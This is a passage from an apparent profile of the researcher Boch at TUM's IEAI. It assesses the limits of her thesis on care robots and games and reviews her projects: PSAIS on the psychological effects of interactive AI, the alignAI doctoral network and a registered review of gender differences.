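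Descriptive findings can still help with such a list. They can show that a moral argument rests on a false belief, as the research on violent games does for the argument that the games should be banned because they cause violence. If everyone agrees that loneliness is bad, findings can also help in choosing between two designs by showing which leaves people lonelier. But they can't determine what to do about the older adults who enjoyed the company of a robot they thought deceptive. A philosopher who cares only about happiness may see no problem, while one who thinks deception is wrong in itself will object even if the users are content. The thesis has no method for deciding between these views, and a psychologist alone could not provide one.

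### The limits Boch concedes

Boch admits that the ethical frameworks she uses are largely Western, and mostly European. She and Thomas suggest that people in collectivist cultures, which put relationships first, prefer robots as companions, while people in individualist cultures prefer them as tools. Much of their evidence comes from comparing Chinese and Korean participants with Germans, which is limited support for a claim about East and West as a whole. They also cite research showing that attitudes towards care robots improved during the pandemic, so a preference that looks cultural may change within a few years.

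She also concedes that care robots, social robots and video games are only a small part of the technology people now use. The biggest omission is chatbots. Her abstract names large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, before any other technology, but none of the four essays is mainly about them. The essay on social robots mentions ChatGPT as a way to make a robot better at conversation. Some of the findings on attachment and deception may well apply to chatbots, but this needs testing because a chatbot has no body and can be with its user all day.

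The thesis's most serious limit is the lack of standard measures, because it affects the main argument. Boch criticises others for not saying how to measure psychological harm, and acknowledges that she hasn't solved the problem either. The studies she reviews use different questionnaires over different periods, and many observe people with a robot only once, which provides little evidence about a relationship that might last years. She and Thomas call for randomised trials with regular follow-ups, and for validated tests of changes in thinking, social skills and well-being. Boch is trying to fill this gap with her project PSAIS (Psychology Impact Assessment for Interactional Systems).

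## What does she lead now, and what has it produced?

Boch started PSAIS in 2024, while still working on her thesis. It is now one of several projects she runs or coordinates as the IEAI's Associate Research Director. According to Bayern Innovativ, she coordinates both the doctoral network alignAI, including its training and contacts with policymakers and industry, and the institute's other research.

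Her promotion probably came between late October 2025 and late May 2026. IEAI still called her a postdoc when she taught a seminar on 23 October, and Boch uses the new title in her post for Women in AI, last updated on 28 May. Neither source gives the year, but she had no doctorate in October 2024, and the post discusses research published up to 2026.

### PSAIS

In her thesis, Boch called for standard measures of psychological effects. PSAIS addresses the earlier question of which effects are worth measuring. For instance, a company that makes a companion chatbot might check whether users feel better after a conversation, but not whether they are seeing less of their friends.

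IEAI's *Psychology Impact Assessment for Interactional Systems* lists two funders, TUM's School of Social Sciences and Technology and the Friedrich Schiedel Fellowship. The fellowship is a programme of the TUM Think Tank, the university's forum for technology and public policy, and supports projects that connect social science with technology. TUM's *Friedrich Schiedel Fellows* lists nine projects for 2024, including a play by Boch's colleague Franziska Poszler about AI and moral decisions. Boch's sponsors were Lütge and Hartmann.

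Boch began with expert workshops. By January 2025 she had held four, with 29 experts from Europe, North America and Oceania, according to IEAI. The participants worked with personas, invented users that help designers imagine how a product would affect a particular kind of person. They then put the effects they had imagined on a map.

IEAI reports that the maps differed somewhat by region. The European experts worried about overuse and about people comparing themselves with unrealistic images of others. The North American experts were more concerned that users would lose skills, become emotionally dependent or develop an unstable sense of self. The experts in Oceania shared the Europeans' worries but also saw benefits for creativity and managing emotions. There were about ten experts per region on average, so these differences could easily come from which experts took part.

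In the consultation that followed, other experts could write to Boch for a ten-page summary of the workshops and answer about six questions on it by 9 February 2025. She presented the results in Munich on 20 February, using a persona called Nemo to show how interactional technologies might affect one person in four areas of life. The table gives one benefit and one risk for each area, taken from the longer lists that IEAI published after the event.

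| Area | Possible benefit | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Stronger online communities | Polarisation |
| Cognitive | Teaching that adapts to the learner | Loss of skills through reliance on AI |
| Emotional | Support and validation | Dependence on online validation |
| Behavioural | Easier health monitoring | Compulsive use |

This is a useful checklist, but developers can't use it to determine when a benefit becomes a risk. Validation appears on both sides of the emotional row, and a user who enjoys it may look much the same in the first week as one who is becoming dependent on it. Researchers would have to follow both users for months to tell them apart. The map is also vague about which technology causes which effect. Polarisation and dependence on online validation are familiar complaints about social media, but they may not apply equally to a care robot or a single-player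 game.

At the event, Boch said that these systems can become "digital pacifiers", on purpose or by accident. They soothe people, but can also lead to compulsive use and emotional detachment from the real world. Users may become dependent because the system comforts them, which would make it hard to remove the risk and keep the benefit. This remains a hypothesis, because the workshops collected experts' opinions about what these technologies do and did not study users.

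The main speaker that evening, Jaimee Stuart of the United Nations University in Macau, warned that cyberpsychologists often study people from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, and that their findings may not hold elsewhere. She said some effects of technology may be universal, but how they show up and how a society responds depend heavily on context.

Her warning applied to PSAIS itself, because Boch wanted a multicultural map but the workshops had no experts from Africa, Asia or South America. The consultation was open to experts anywhere and may have filled part of the gap, but IEAI didn't report how many people replied or where they lived. The gap matters because cultures may disagree about what counts as a risk. If people in collectivist cultures prefer robots as companions, as Boch and Thomas suggested, they might not see attachment to a robot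 as a problem.

Someone in the audience asked whether any of these effects were new, given that books and newspapers also change how people think and feel. The speakers and the audience discussed whether the scale, speed and personalisation of AI make a difference. A map of possible effects isn't enough to answer the question, which would take a comparison between, say, people who confide in a chatbot and people who escape into novels.

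After the event, Boch's team promised to publish a report, link each effect to existing research, recruit experts from the three missing regions and develop a framework for measuring the effects. Twenty-one months later, neither the report nor the framework seems to have appeared. IEAI's *Psyche.AI*, updated on 26 November 2026, describes PSAIS as ongoing and includes neither among its publications. So far, PSAIS has produced a provisional list of effects to measure, and IEAI has released short summaries of the regional workshops.

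### alignAI

alignAI is a much bigger project. It is a Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral network, an EU scheme in which institutions in several countries train doctoral candidates together. IEAI puts the EU's contribution at over €3.5 million, which pays for 13 candidates for three years. They work at TUM, the technical universities of Eindhoven and Denmark, the Technion in Israel, and Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority for the Copenhagen area. Two Swiss institutions, the university EPFL and the research institute Idiap, have another four candidates, for a total of 17.

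Four companies offer placements: the media groups DPG Media and ESH Médias, the data firm Datacation, and Fujitsu, which had already supported the IEAI's accountability research. Idiap's *ALIGNAI* dates the project from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2028, but the candidates and their supervisors didn't hold their launch week in Munich until May 2025.

The alignAI project aims to develop language models that fit human values and respond to people's individual needs and preferences, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. This sense of "alignment" is broader and more everyday than the one often used in AI safety research, which is making sure that a powerful AI pursues the goals its developers intended. The project is based on two principles, explainability and fairness. Explainability should help people understand and check what a model does, and fairness should give them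 equal access to AI and make sure that its decisions affect them equally.

These principles do not specify whose values a model should follow. According to IEAI, a panel discussed this question during the launch week and concluded that values are plural and depend on context. The network therefore needs to explain why fairness should apply everywhere, which is also a problem for Boch's 2023 remarks on human rights.

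Even people who agree on their values may have to trade one against another. In an exercise that week, the candidates played social workers, police, developers and survivors' groups deciding how an AI system should screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. They chose which data the system should use, such as health records or credit scores, and how readily it should flag a case. A system that flags more cases finds more children in danger, but it also puts more innocent families under suspicion. Explainability doesn't remove that choice, though it would help people see who made it and how.

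The candidates apply these ideas to education, mental health and news. According to IEAI's *alignAI*, nine each focus on one of these uses, with social scientists and humanities scholars paired with technical researchers. The other eight study questions common to all three.

By the end of the launch week, the candidates had a first idea for each use. IEAI's *alignAI Gets to Work* describes a game to teach schoolchildren digital literacy and ethical reflection, and a study of how AI could help journalists and readers without spreading misinformation. The news group drew on *Il Foglio AI*, an Italian newspaper written by AI. For mental health, the candidates proposed a chatbot that would look up relevant documents before answering, to guide parents through the care system when their child may have a psychological condition.

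The chatbot avoids much of what worried Boch about mental-health bots in 2023, because it would help parents reach professionals and would not treat the child itself. But a wrong answer might send a family to the wrong office and delay care by months, and parents would probably tell it sensitive things about a child who had not agreed to share them. The group did stress data protection, and it would be unfair to judge proposals from four days of work as finished products.

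Boch's role in the network is mainly organisational, so she deserves some credit if it runs well, but the findings are the candidates' own. IEAI first named her and Caitlin Corrigan as joint coordinators, and the two presented the network together at the launch. By February 2026, IEAI listed Lütge and Boch as the project leads. Other academics direct parts of the research, including Anna Keune at TUM, Stephan Wensveen in Eindhoven and Sneha Das in Denmark, whom TUM's *Aligning LLM Technologies with Societal Values (alignAI)* lists as co-principal investigators. Lütge supervises the two candidates based at the IEAI, Julia Li and Simay Toplu.

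The most detailed result from 2026 is about journalism and comes from a paper Boch did not co-write. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) starts from the observation that employers often consult staff about AI without giving them much influence. Two doctoral researchers interviewed ten people, most of them journalists, at a local newspaper or similar newsroom in continental Europe, for about an hour each. The interviewees cared more about keeping editors in control, having someone answer for mistakes, and being able to understand the tools than about saving time. They also wanted their employer to treat helping with AI policy as part of the job rather than an extra burden.

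Sorrentino and colleagues call the difference between being formally included and having real influence a "perception gap". To address it, they propose a grid for planning how staff take part. The grid plots how much influence people have, from merely knowing about a tool to helping build the arrangements around it, against where they have it, from their own work to organisation-wide policy and beyond. Taking part should be voluntary, and a reporter with a deadline might reasonably want less of it than an editor. This approach is more realistic than assuming that everyone should be as involved as possible.

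The evidence is thin, though. All ten interviewees worked in one newsroom, and half were in their fifties. The paper's abstract presents the interviews as evidence that trust in AI depends on how much influence people feel they have, but they can only show that these ten people thought it did. The paper illustrates the grid with a scenario but does not test it in a working newsroom. It also acknowledges that a newsroom can decide how its staff use a language model but usually has no say in the data or goals the developer used to train it, a limit that affects alignAI as a whole.

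Li is studying a more basic problem, which is what people mean by "values". She told IEAI in 2026 that she had produced a first framework of how academics and policymakers use the word differently when they write about alignment. That should help the network's members avoid misunderstanding each other. Neither her framework nor the journalism study yet shows that anyone has made a language model better aligned, but the project runs until August 2028.

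### The gender review

Boch volunteers as the psychology lead at WAI Labs, the Women in AI initiative for which she wrote her post. She heads a systematic review there of how the psychological effects of AI differ by gender. A systematic review is a search for all the studies on a question under rules the researchers set in advance. Boch's team has registered the review with PROSPERO, a public register of such reviews, which makes it harder to change the rules later to suit the results.

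The review covers five types of system:

- chatbots and voice assistants
- AI companions and other virtual characters
- social robots
- recommender systems, such as the feeds on social media
- virtual reality and games that use AI

To qualify, a study must be peer-reviewed, date from 2016 to 2026, measure a psychological outcome such as anxiety or social connectedness, and consider gender in some way. The team searches five databases separately for each type of system. In Scopus, the chatbot search alone returned 106 entries.

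Three people screen each study independently and discuss any disagreement, and Boch makes the final decision. She has two co-researchers, so she is probably one of the three screeners. If so, she settles disputes in which she has already taken a side. That is common in small teams and not a serious flaw, but an outsider would be a better judge.

Publication bias is a bigger threat. Many researchers routinely record their participants' gender but mention it in the paper only if it made a difference, so the review may miss studies that found none. Boch's team makes this worse by excluding unpublished work, and the review could easily conclude that men and women differ more than they do. The ten-year window is also a problem, because people's reactions to a voice assistant in 2016 may reveal little about how they respond to a chatbot that can hold a long and convincing conversation.

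The review could still help with the conflict in Boch's thesis over whether social robots should seem feminine. In her post, she says that if women were more anxious with male-voiced chatbots, she might recommend a gender-neutral voice as the default. With good evidence on the size of such effects, designers could at least see what they give up by choosing one voice over another.

Boch planned to submit the paper by the last quarter of 2026. There is no sign of a published version as of early December, but peer review usually takes months, so this would be expected even if she met her deadline.

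### Psyche.AI, teaching and other roles

The IEAI has gathered its research on psychology and AI in a hub called Psyche.AI, named after the heroine of Greek myth. It describes the hub as a central contact point for anyone who wants to work with the institute on the subject. Boch is the only contact named, so she appears to run the hub, although her title there is Associate Research Director.

So far, Psyche.AI appears to be more a collection of existing work than a new research programme. Of the 24 publications in its portfolio, 15 date from before 2026, including three of the four essays in Boch's thesis or closely related versions of them. The newer ones include encyclopedia entries on emotion recognition and on one-sided relationships with AI, and a study of how people on TikTok use the language of therapy to talk about relationships. The portfolio also includes a guide to virtual reality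 in engineering education from the TUM Think Tank's group on immersive realities. IEAI lists all of these without authors, so the list is not evidence that Boch wrote every one.

Boch also teaches. At the seminar in October 2025, she and Poszler introduced 11 doctoral candidates from across TUM to AI ethics. Boch covered the theory and the role of culture in the morning. In May 2026 she moderated the opening session of the institute's Responsible AI Forum, which was about what is missing from discussions of responsible AI, according to a news item published with IEAI's *AIRIS* (2026). She volunteers as an ambassador for Women in AI in Germany and for Women in Games. Her collaborators include the philosopher Katie Evans.
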